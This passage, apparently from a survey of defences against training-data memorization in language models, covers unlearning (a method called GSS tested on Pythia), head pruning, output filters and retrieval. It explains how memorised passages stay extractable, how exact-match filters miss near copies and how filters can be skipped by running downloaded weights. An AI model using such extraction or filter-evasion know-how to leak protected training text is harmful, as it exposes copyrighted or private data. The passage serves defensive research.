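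*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* reports a more recent attempt, tested on passages that Pythia models had memorised. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) calls its method GSS:

| | Passages reproduced, before and after | Perplexity on test text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 52.87% → 6.93% | 21.75 → 28.26 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.31% → 6.96% | 19.46 → 29.15 |

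After treatment, the larger model predicted the test text worse than the untreated smaller model, so the treatment erased more than the whole benefit of the extra weights. More than 84% of the passages remained extractable with the methods that raised perplexity no more than GSS did. Unlike fine-tuning data, pretraining data has no clear boundary between what to remove and what to keep, which may explain why prediction worsened so much.

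Unlearning can work on text from any point in training, but the developer must know which text to remove. A low extraction rate afterwards is weak evidence that the text is gone, because Duan and colleagues found latent memories and Liu and colleagues recovered book passages by fine-tuning. Head pruning doesn't require a list of texts, but a low extraction rate after pruning is also weak evidence that the text is gone.

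### Output filters

The last chance to reduce leakage is when the model answers a user, when an output filter can compare the answer with a list of protected text and block or change any match. The filter needs no retraining and affects only the answers it blocks or changes. *Apertus* describes such filters as treating the symptom, because the memorised text remains in the weights. Anyone who can download the weights can also run the model without the filter.

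A filter that blocks only exact copies of training text misses near copies. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B with greedy decoding, such a filter would have let through more than three-fifths of the passages whose 50-token suffixes the model reproduced to within five edits.

A stricter filter catches more copied text but also blocks more legitimate text. Five edits can break a 50-token passage into at most six matching pieces, at least one of which must be eight tokens or longer, so a filter that blocked every eight-token match would catch all of these near copies. It would also block many common phrases, quotations and standard legal formulas, and it could still miss a translation or a close paraphrase.

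Supplying relevant documents with the user's question can lower the total amount of training data extracted, and developers sometimes hope it will make the model rely less on what it memorised. However, the strongly memorised passages that Satvaty and colleagues tested could still be extracted when documents were supplied, and longer prefixes made them even harder to suppress.
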